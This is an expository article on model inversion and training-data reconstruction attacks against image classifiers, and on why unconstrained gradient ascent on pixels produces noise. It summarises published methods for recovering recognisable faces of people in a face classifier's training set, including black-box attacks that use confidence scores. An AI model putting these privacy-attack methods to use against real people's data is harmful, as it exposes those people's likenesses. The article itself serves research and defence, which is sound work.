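# Reconstructing training examples and class prototypes from trained neural networks, and why unconstrained optimisation of the input gives noise

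## What can be recovered from a trained model

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, but after training the developer keeps or publishes only the network's weights, a long list of numbers. Reconstruction research aims to produce images from the trained network. Some of this research is meant to help people understand networks, by finding pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of one. Other research examines privacy risks, such as whether someone who has a face classifier could work out what the people in its training data look like, or even recover a photograph of them.

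Research on interpreting networks and research on reconstruction attacks share tools. For example, DeepDream began as a way to interpret networks, but *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ten reconstruction attacks, counts it as an attack.

### Training and inversion

Write the classifier as f(x, θ), where x is the input, a list of pixel values, and θ is the list of weights. The function returns one score per class, the logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A loss L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. Training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training examples:

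minimise L(f(x, θ), y) over θ, with the examples (x, y) fixed.

Inversion keeps the formula and changes which part may move:

minimise L(f(x, θ), y) over x, with the weights θ and the wanted label y fixed.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*) trained a ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer image network, on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. Each input x is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with red, green and blue values for each pixel, so x has 150,528 entries, and f returns 530 logits. The network classifies 95.8% of test photographs correctly.

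### A unit, a person, a photograph

Between the pixels and the logits, the network computes many intermediate values, each produced by a part of the network called a unit. One unit in the face classifier might take high values when a picture contains glasses. To find out, a researcher can search for an input that makes the unit's value as large as possible. This is called activation maximisation, or usually feature visualisation when the aim is to show people what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, lists other targets for the same search: a channel (one kind of unit repeated at every position in the image), a whole layer, or the logit of a class. A researcher could also look through the dataset for pictures that give the unit a high value, but the article argues that synthesising an input separates what causes the response from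 what merely tends to accompany the cause. The synthesised input need not resemble any existing photograph.

A class prototype is a synthetic input that shows typical features of a class without copying any one training example. If the target is one of the 530 people, the prototype would be a plausible picture of that person. Privacy researchers call the search for such a picture model inversion. It succeeds if the face is recognisably that person's, whatever the pose or background.

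Recovering a particular FaceScrub photograph is a harder test, because the pose and background have to match too. This is data reconstruction in the strict sense. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered training images from the weights of small networks. They distinguish this from model inversion, which yields images that may be close in meaning to training images but are not samples from the training set. Wen and colleagues apply "data reconstruction" to all ten attacks they compare, including model inversion, though they note the objection that model inversion recovers only a representative of each class. The strict sense is more useful, because a convincing portrait of the right celebrity is evidence that the network holds information about that face, but weak evidence about whether any single photograph can be recovered.

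In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate photograph and tries only to determine whether it was in the training set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) puts this in the same family of attacks as reconstruction.

### What the searcher has to work with

Anyone with access to the weights (white-box access) can compute every intermediate value and derivative. Feature visualisation normally relies on this access, since the network's output does not include the activations of its internal units. The method of Haim and colleagues also starts from the weights.

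Model inversion can also work in the black-box setting, where the attacker submits images and sees only the outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the winning label. *Robust Privacy* (2026) credits Fredrikson and colleagues, who published the first such attack in 2015, with recovering recognisable faces from confidence values alone. Wen and colleagues class the same attack as white-box, because it computes derivatives through the network. An attacker who sees precise confidences can also estimate a derivative without access to the network's internals, by slightly changing one pixel value and measuring how the output changes. For the FaceScrub network, however, a full estimate takes about 150,000 queries, and the search needs a new one at every step. Some later black-box attacks therefore search over the short input code of an image generator instead of over pixels. *Robust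 Privacy* also describes an attack that needs only the labels, which makes small changes to an image and tracks when the label changes.

Holding the weights also doesn't guarantee a usable derivative. Developers often round a network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers so that it runs more efficiently. A rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative there is zero. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that this blocked the original version of one white-box attack.

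An attacker may also have two versions of a model, from before and after it was trained on new examples. Updates-Leak, one of the attacks in Wen and colleagues' comparison, exploits the difference between the two versions' outputs. The attacker trains many imitation models, updates them in similar ways, and learns from them how a change in outputs relates to the examples that caused it. Recovering examples from shared gradients is a separate problem, because the attacker starts with gradients that a participant in joint training computed on particular examples rather than with a finished network.

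Wen and colleagues add the attacker's knowledge of the data to the inventory. This knowledge can be absent, general (the pictures show human faces) or specific (such as other pictures of the same person).

### Following the input gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of a network output with respect to each input value. For person k in the FaceScrub network, it is a list of 150,528 numbers, written ∇ₓf_k(x, θ). Each number is the rate at which that person's logit changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which is used in training to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, also computes the input gradient if it is continued back to the pixels.

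Gradient ascent takes a small step along the input gradient, recomputes it, and steps again:

x ← x + η ∇ₓf_k(x, θ), with η a small step size.

The reason it works is that a smooth function looks linear from close up. For a small change δ to the image,

f_k(x + δ, θ) ≈ f_k(x, θ) + ⟨∇ₓf_k(x, θ), δ⟩,

where the angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Among all changes of the same Euclidean length, the one along the gradient makes that sum largest. The search can start from random noise, a grey field or a photograph, and the choice matters. Wen and colleagues observe that Fredrikson's attack always ends at a confident input near its starting point.

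The same derivatives produce an adversarial example if the search starts from a photograph and is limited to tiny changes. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial example as an image x + ε that a person can hardly tell from the correctly classified original x, but that the network assigns to a different class.

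Most searches for a recognisable picture add a prior, which is any assumption about what inputs look like. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) expresses this as minimising ℓ(x) + λR(x), a form that many others have used. Here ℓ(x) measures how far the network's response to x is from the desired one, R(x) is a penalty that grows as x departs from some notion of a natural image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ℓ(x). A very simple R penalises extreme pixel values. A much more complex prior can be a second network trained on a large collection of photographs.

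### What photographs have in common

The number of possible 224 by 224 colour images, with 256 levels per colour value, has more than 362,000 digits, and hardly any of these images show anything recognisable. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews the evidence that natural images fill a very small fraction of the possibilities, beginning with the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. In one experiment it describes, Kersten had people guess missing pixels in pictures with 16 grey levels. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that each missing pixel carried about 1.4 bits of information, out of a possible 4.

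The data manifold, the geometric version of this idea, is a thin, low-dimensional set of possible inputs near which real data lie. Turning the head slightly or dimming the light moves a face photograph along the manifold, while changing every pixel by an independent random amount moves it in an off-manifold direction.

Any greyscale picture is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and orientations. The spatial frequency f of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shading, such as the lit and dark sides of a face, while fine hair and sharp edges require high frequencies. The finest horizontal or vertical stripes possible in a 224-pixel picture alternate every pixel, giving 112 cycles.

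Field (1987) measured the amplitude (strength) of these patterns in six photographs of scenes without buildings or roads, and found that it falls roughly as 1/f. Patterns at 100 cycles are then about a tenth as strong as patterns at 10. White noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others, has the same amplitude at every frequency. Field attributes the fall in natural scenes to their having much the same statistics from near and from far. If so, every octave (a doubling of frequency, say from 10 to 20 cycles) should hold the same energy. The number of distinct patterns in an octave grows as f², so the energy per pattern, which is amplitude squared, has to shrink as 1/f². Simoncelli and Olshausen report that the cause is still disputed, and that rival explanations include edges and the spread of object sizes.

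Across patterns from 1 to 112 cycles, white noise has three quarters of its energy in the top octave (56 to 112 cycles), while a picture that follows 1/f exactly has about 15% there.

The 1/f rule is an average, and Field names a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. Measured exponents typically range from 0.8 to 1.6, according to *Nature in motion*, a study of how human vision responds to moving scenes. Amplitude falls faster in photographs of faces than in landscapes. In *Artists portray human faces with the Fourier statistics of complex natural scenes*, Redies, Hänisch and colleagues (2007) fitted power spectra (power is amplitude squared) for some 9,000 face photographs from two databases. The average slopes were −3.26 and −3.54, against −2.03 for natural scenes, so the amplitude in a face photograph falls as about 1/f^1.6 to 1/f^1.8. Plain backdrops contribute to this. When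 Redies and colleagues replaced an office background with white in 30 of the pictures, the slope became steeper in every one. In the FaceScrub example, strong fine-grained texture is therefore an even clearer sign of an unreal image than it would be in a landscape.

However, a natural spectrum is not enough to make an image look natural. Simoncelli and Olshausen reshaped random noise to have such a spectrum, and the result looks like clouds, with no edges or contours.

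### One score, very many images

A problem is ill-posed when the available information does not determine the answer. Inverting a class score is badly ill-posed because the image has 150,528 unknown values and the score is a single number. Balasubramanian and colleagues explain that the inputs sharing one value of a smooth score form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, provided the gradient is nonzero at all of them. At any point on this surface, one direction (the input gradient) changes the score, and 150,527 independent directions leave it unchanged, at least for small steps.

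This would be true of any smooth function, and the images on the surface could still all have been pictures of the right class. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this by moving along the surface from a photograph of a goose towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they took the difference between the current image and the terrier, removed the part that lay along the input gradient, moved by a fraction of the remainder, and added a small correction to keep the confidence up. The final image is plainly a dog, but a normally trained ResNet-50 classified it and every image on the way as a goose with very high confidence. In a run with about 1,000 source photographs and five targets for each, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of 0.008 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network's confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight lines between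 the source and final images.

Using more of the output adds constraints, but too few to determine the image. All 530 logits of the FaceScrub network give only 530 equations for 150,528 unknowns. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 1,000 output values from an object classifier to produce five visibly different images for which the network's outputs were practically equivalent. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for whole classes. The top probabilities for inverted images were distributed much like those for real examples, although people could not recognise what the images showed. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found anything like the training data.

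The outputs can still be informative. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), which also calls inversion a difficult ill-posed problem, trained a second network to invert the first and found surprisingly rich information about the image even in the predicted class probabilities. But the second network had learned from natural images, and *Feature Visualization* warns that with a strong learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the model under study and which from the prior.

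Exact recovery of training images is conceivable because the weights contain far more numbers than the outputs do. A search that uses only a class score lacks this information, and countless images have the same score. Which of them the search finds depends on the starting point, the path of the search and the prior. Without a prior, as Haim and colleagues note, the result is usually noise.

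## Gradient ascent on pixels and the images it produces

### The plain algorithm

Plain gradient ascent needs only a starting image, an objective and a step size. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a typical version as pseudocode. For person k in the FaceScrub network, it would run like this:

1. Draw each of the 150,528 pixel values at random between 0 and 1. The result is the starting image x.
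2. Run the network on x and compute the objective J(x), here the logarithm of the probability for person k.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels to get the input gradient g = ∇ₓJ(x).
4. Replace x with x + ηg, where η is the step size.
5. Clip the result, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the probability has passed a chosen threshold or the search has used up its steps.

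Clipping keeps x a valid picture and stops it from growing without limit. A linear unit, with value ⟨w, x⟩ for a list of weights w, has no largest value unless x is bounded. If x must keep a fixed Euclidean length, the best x is proportional to w, so the picture shows the weights. If each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the best x has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues fixed the length in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), and found that forcing the pixels into the range from 0 to 1 gave worse results on handwritten digits. Neither bound requires neighbouring pixels to be similar, so neither discourages fine-grained noise.

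### Logits and probabilities

The objective for a class can be its logit f_k or its probability, which the softmax computes as

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

The probability depends on every logit. Suppose that all 530 logits start at 0, so that each person has a probability of 1/530. Raising f_k to about 10.9 gives person k a probability of 99%, but so does leaving f_k at 0 and lowering the other 529 logits to −10.9. In the second case the picture has gained evidence against everyone else and none for person k. The gradient of the log-probability has a part for each route:

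∇ₓ log p_k = ∇ₓf_k − Σ_j p_j ∇ₓf_j.

The first term points towards a higher logit for person k. The second points away from whichever people currently have high probabilities.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits for this reason. They also tried probabilities, found the pictures less clear, and took this as confirmation. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but offers a rival explanation, that the softmax is hard to optimise through. This is possibly because the gradient of p_k equals the expression above multiplied by p_k, so at a probability of 1/530 it is 530 times smaller than the gradient of log p_k.

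Simonyan and colleagues' result fits both explanations. A better test is to maximise the log-probability, which is highest for the same images as the probability but whose gradient lacks the shrinking factor. *Feature Visualization* mentions trying a version of this and seeing no improvement over raw probabilities. That counts against the rival explanation, but it is only a practitioner's impression, without measurements. The choice between logit and probability can't be the main source of the noise, because noise also appears when the target is an internal unit and the softmax isn't involved.

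### What the early searches produced

Activation maximisation began with very small images. Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network without labels, on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of nature photographs. Starting from random pixels, they maximised the total input to one unit and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. The results looked interpretable, with some third-layer units producing shapes resembling digits and others producing corners. For most units, nine random starts led to roughly the same image. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single image, and Erhan and colleagues suggested that the method had worked only because the smaller datasets were simple.

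Simonyan and colleagues moved to full-sized photographs, using a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c is the logit of class c and I is the image. The second term penalises large pixel values, so the search was already mildly constrained. They started from an all-zero image, which for their network represented the average training photograph. The resulting images contain recognisable parts of the class, such as dog faces and fox ears, often repeated across the image.

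In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied what units respond to by finding the real images, outside the training set, that activated them most, rather than by synthesising new ones. They used optimisation to find the smallest change r that would make the network give a photograph x a chosen wrong label. They minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label) while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest c that still changed the label. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. The network labelled every altered image shown in the paper as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, they compared such changes with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable,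 yet a small network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes found by the search brought accuracy down to zero, although they were about sixteen times smaller. Random noise is therefore not especially effective against a classifier. The patterns a search finds may look like static, but their pixels fit the network's weights very closely.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, maximised the activations of units in every layer of a network much like AlexNet. They describe the results of unconstrained ascent as "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. They offer a tentative explanation for the high frequencies. Photographs have little energy in fine patterns, so the first-layer filters that detect these patterns respond weakly. In one experiment,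 the five filters for the finest edges had an average activation of 5.4, against 90 for the five coarsest. Later layers may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights. A small change in fine detail would then raise the activation more than an equal change in broad shading.

By 2017 the noise was a well-known problem. *Feature Visualization* applied the search to GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and got images full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, even with a carefully tuned step size. If the search runs long enough, the images also show some of what the unit detects in real photographs, but the noise dominates. According to the article, part of the problem comes from how the network shrinks its internal images from layer to layer.

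### Fooling images, with and without the gradient

One way to test whether the input gradient alone causes unrecognisable images is to search for images without computing it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran such a search on two trained networks. These were LeNet, a small classifier with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which had a 42.6% error rate on ImageNet.

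Their method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the image with the highest probability so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, alters it at random, and runs the new image through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaces that image. The algorithm uses the network's outputs but no derivatives.

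Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts at random and changes independently of its neighbours. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The CPPN combines functions such as sines and Gaussians, so its images tend to be smooth, symmetrical or repetitive. Visitors to a website had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the person had given them. CPPNs could therefore produce recognisable images, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get them.

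| Encoding | Network | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | LeNet (MNIST) | 200 | 99.99% |
| CPPN | LeNet (MNIST) | 200 | 99.99% |
| Direct | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| CPPN | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images from both encodings look nothing like handwriting. On ImageNet, the direct encoding failed for most classes, but for 45 classes it produced images resembling television static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. AlexNet was about as confident on the CPPN images as on real photographs. Its median confidence was 60.3% on ImageNet's validation photographs, and 86.7% on the ones it classified correctly.

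Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on AlexNet. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus slight random noise (a standard deviation of 1/255) and maximised the softmax probability until it reached 99.99%. The 20 example images they show are mostly unrecognisable. So the softmax doesn't prevent gradient ascent from reaching very high confidence, though it may affect how the images look.

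The evolutionary search found high-scoring static without using derivatives, so the gradient can't be the whole cause. AlexNet itself gives high scores to images that look like nothing. But their static look comes from the search, because the direct encoding starts with random pixels and changes them one by one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether noise scores higher than a good picture would. The gradient still makes such images much easier to find, since 20,000 generations of random changes were not enough for most ImageNet classes.

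A search that removed all high-frequency noise could still end in an unrecognisable image, as the CPPN images show. They have clean lines and repeated shapes, but a person who doesn't know the label would not guess it. With the label, the connection is often visible. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not all of its typical features. When they erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so extra copies add to the score even where a real object would have only one.

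Many fooling images also fool networks other than the one they were made for. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random initial weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the CPPN images, although only 6% of the images got at least 99% confidence from both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on the label for only around 20%. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes later work that uses gradients to make related images at ImageNet scale. These images transfer between architectures substantially worse than ordinary adversarial examples do. The patterns therefore partly reflect what different networks learn from the same data, but some are specific to one network.

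Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness by retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST, they repeated this until new CPPN images were being tested on a fifteenth network, where the median confidence was still 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, which is easier than detecting everything that isn't a photograph.

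### Faces from shallow models

Direct optimisation has also produced recognisable pictures. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used black-and-white photographs of 40 people, with 10,304 pixels per image and seven training images per person. Starting from an image of zeros, they maximised p_k, the probability of person k, by using gradient descent to minimise 1 − p_k.

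They attacked three classifiers: softmax regression, which has no hidden layers; a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units; and a network with two hidden layers, each trained as a denoising autoencoder to restore corrupted inputs. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, saw each reconstruction next to five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was absent. For softmax regression, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers identified the person up to 87% of the time when their photograph was present. Guessing would have given just under 20%. The second model yielded only a faint outline of a face, and the third yielded a blurry face.

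Gradient ascent succeeds with softmax regression because the model is simple. Each logit is linear in the pixels, f_k = ⟨w_k, x⟩ + b_k, so its input gradient is the weight vector w_k at every point in the search, and each step adds some combination of these vectors to the image. During training, each update adds to w_k a positive multiple of the photographs of person k and subtracts multiples of everyone else's. Apart from traces of the initial weights, the reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of 280 photographs of faces, and we would expect it to look like a face.

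In a deep convolutional network, by contrast, the gradient changes from one image to the next and passes back through many layers of filters. For the FaceScrub network, the optimisation must also determine nearly 15 times as many input values. Fredrikson and colleagues' results suggest that the type of model matters even when the image size and the people stay the same. Their two models with hidden layers made fewer classification errors than softmax regression (4.2% and 3.3%, against 7.5%) but gave worse pictures.

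Plain optimisation was already insufficient for the third model. Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the first layer's internal code instead of over pixels. At every step they decoded the image, filtered it to remove noise and sharpen it, and encoded it again. They report that this removed a substantial amount of noise. Later attacks on modern face classifiers rely on much stronger assumptions about what faces look like. For example, *The Secret Revealer* learned a prior from public images and improved identification accuracy by about 75% over existing work.

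Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the black-box version of the attack, which estimates the gradients from the model's confidence values. For softmax regression, the reconstructions looked identical to those made with exact gradients. On the other two models, each experiment would have taken 50 to 80 days. Rounding the reported confidences to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognisable.

### Recent vision models

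Plain ascent still tends to produce noise on current networks. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) searched for images that move the internal activations of a ResNet-50 in a direction associated with a concept such as "car" or "horse". They note that optimising for this alone often gives high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, so they randomly rotate, scale and crop the image during the search. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) lists high-frequency noise among the central challenges of feature visualisation.

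The problem also affects models other than classifiers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. It describes high-frequency noise as a failure mode and uses four techniques to counter it. This evidence is mostly qualitative, because researchers now treat the noise as a known obstacle and add constraints from the outset.

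The plain algorithm sometimes fails to reach a high score. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* ran it on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and on classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. CLIP often required a different update rule, and the more resistant classifiers sometimes needed momentum or added noise. For two of the classifiers, the search failed on one class each.

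The same networks can yield much better pictures if the search changes the image differently. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) cautions that unconstrained pixel optimisation can find patterns that exploit one model's quirks. It therefore uses a method that Fort and Whitaker introduced in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), which builds the image as a sum of layers at several resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels upwards, and optimises them all together. The method still follows the network's gradient and uses no second network trained to generate photographs, so the gradient must contain usable information about real objects as well as noise.

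## How pooling and strided convolution put high frequencies into the gradient

Part of the noise in an input gradient comes from the layers that shrink the image. The FaceScrub ResNet-152 halves the width and height of its internal images five times, from 224 positions to 7. Backpropagation runs through the same layers in reverse, so it enlarges a 7 by 7 grid of derivatives to 224 by 224. The type of layer determines how backpropagation fills the extra positions.

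### Backwards through a stride of 2

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The stride is the distance between stops, so a stride of 2 makes the output half as wide and half as high as the input.

In the backward pass, the layer takes the derivative at each output position, multiplies it by each kernel weight, and passes the result to the pixel that weight was applied to. *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) describes this step as a transposed convolution, which is equivalent to inserting zeros between the derivatives and then using the kernel to spread each derivative over neighbouring positions.

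In a small example, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply a 2 by 2 kernel with stride 2 to a 16 by 16 image of ones and add up the outputs. The kernel has (1, 1) in its top row and (1, −1) in its bottom row. The windows don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and the derivative of the sum with respect to that pixel is that weight. The gradient is therefore the kernel tiled 64 times, with −1 at the bottom right of every block and 1 everywhere else. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and the derivative would be their sum, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

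The tiled gradient is the sum of a constant 0.5 and three patterns of amplitude 0.5: stripes that alternate every row, stripes that alternate every column, and a checkerboard. So three quarters of its energy is in the finest patterns an image can contain, which are very weak in most photographs.

Many networks use 3 by 3 kernels with stride 2, and these windows overlap unevenly. Along a row, pixels alternate between falling in one window and falling in two. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. A kernel size divisible by the stride makes the overlap even, but the weights can still produce a grid, as in the 2 by 2 example. Several such layers in a row often make the unevenness worse and create patterns at several scales.

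The extreme case is a 1 by 1 kernel with stride 2, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain. It skips three quarters of the positions, so they receive no gradient from it. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect by reconstructing an image from the activations of an untrained ResNet-34. Plain gradient descent gives a noisier image with the usual strided layers than with bilinear downsampling, which blends neighbouring positions.

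The gradient is still correct. In the 2 by 2 example, brightening a bottom-right pixel does lower the sum. The grid appears because the output depends more strongly on some pixels than on others. Odena and colleagues suggest that this could make adversarial examples worse, but they did not investigate it.

### Max-pooling and average-pooling

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so a 2 by 2 window holding 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 outputs 0.9. A tiny change to the 0.9 changes the output by the same amount, while tiny changes to the other three do nothing. The position of the 0.9 therefore receives the whole derivative, and the others get zero. The position of the largest value varies from window to window, so the gradient is a scatter of isolated points instead of a regular grid. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the less organised high-frequency patterns they saw alongside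 checkerboards in DeepDream images.

Average-pooling gives each of the four positions in a window a quarter of the derivative. It is a strided convolution whose weights are all equal, so the tiled kernel is flat. If a derivative of 1 arrives at every output, average-pooling produces a uniform gradient of 0.25. Max-pooling produces a gradient with the same average, but three quarters of its energy is in differences between positions in the same window.

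Kinoshita and Kiya removed the checkerboard by inserting a fixed averaging layer before each strided convolution. This also raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 81.2% to 86.2%, so the network doesn't need the checkerboard to classify well. But the averaging also changes the network's forward pass, which could by itself explain the improvement.

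### Measurements on whole networks

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much high-frequency content each layer adds, to find out why gradient-based attribution maps look noisy. An attribution map shows how much each pixel matters to a decision. They computed the strength of every spatial frequency in the maps, averaged over 1,000 images and then over all orientations. The resulting curve of strength against frequency is called the Fourier signature, and the slope of a straight line fitted to it summarises it in one number. A steep negative slope means mostly broad patterns, and a slope near zero means that fine patterns are about as strong as broad ones, as in white noise.

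Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient of a ResNet-50 from the output back to the input and found that the slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling operation and stayed roughly stable between them. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same trend, so the excess high-frequency content comes from the architecture rather than from training. When they replaced both max-pooling and strided convolution with average-pooling, the gradient had much less high-frequency content, though some remained at the very highest frequencies.

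The size of each jump is hard to interpret, because the internal images change size there and slopes at different sizes aren't comparable, as Muzellec and colleagues point out. Comparing the two versions of the network at the same layer avoids this problem. But the substitution changed two kinds of layer at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The results are clearer for VGG16, an older network that shrinks its images only by pooling. Max-pooling again added high frequencies, while average-pooling reduced them. The convolutions between the pooling layers smoothed the gradient somewhat. Setting the max-pooling stride to 1, so that it no longer shrank the image, reduced the excess high frequencies, but raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

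Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the gradient's high frequencies help the linear approximation predict the network's output after a small change to the image. They removed progressively more of these frequencies and measured the prediction error. For ResNet-50, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient even when they kept only the very lowest frequencies. Replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave larger errors.

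The result also held for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for ViT, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and has no pooling layers. On these two networks, zeros and shuffled gradients gave errors about ten times as large as the most heavily filtered gradient. Smooth blobs at random positions gave errors at least twice as large, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the result.

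Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise. That may be reasonable for attribution, but the high frequencies still contribute to gradient ascent in proportion to their energy. If g_L and g_H are the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the gradient, a step η(g_L + g_H) changes the score by about η(‖g_L‖² + ‖g_H‖²). The high frequencies may therefore have a large effect on the score during gradient ascent, even if they have little effect for most other changes to an image.

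Filtering the gradient did improve attribution. Muzellec and colleagues scored each map by restoring or deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracking the network's confidence. For plain gradient maps on ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28. Pooling remains a standard explanation for noisy gradients in convolutional networks, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, cites it.

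Filtering helped ViT less, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to its lack of pooling and its smoother gradients. But *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, also needs a low-pass filter to suppress high-frequency artefacts, so pooling can't be their only source.

### Shattered gradients

Pooling affects how the gradient varies across the pixels of one image, but in deep networks the gradient can also change abruptly between similar images. The usual cause is the rectifier, or ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of convolutions, rectifiers and max-pooling is linear in its input as long as the same units are on and the maximum in each pooling window stays at the same position. A small change to the image can switch some units on or off, which makes the gradient jump.

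In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this in untrained networks with a single number as input and 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

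Their theory assumes that each input switches on half the units in every layer, and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Half of the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. The correlation between the two inputs' gradients is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

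Residual networks, such as the FaceScrub ResNet-152, are affected much less because they add each block's input to its output. If such a network also normalises its activations and multiplies each block's contribution by a factor β, the correlation falls only as roughly 1/(β√L). At 100 layers, the theory gives 0.7 for β = 0.1 and 0.1 for β = 1.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains why such irregularities can dominate a gradient while barely affecting the output. Differentiation multiplies the size of each ripple in a function by its frequency. A term 0.01 sin(1000x) changes the output by at most 0.01 but contributes up to 10 to the derivative. "Frequency" here means the number of ripples as one pixel's value changes, not the number of stripes across a picture. SmoothGrad, a common way to clean up attribution maps,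 suppresses the fast ripples by averaging the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image.

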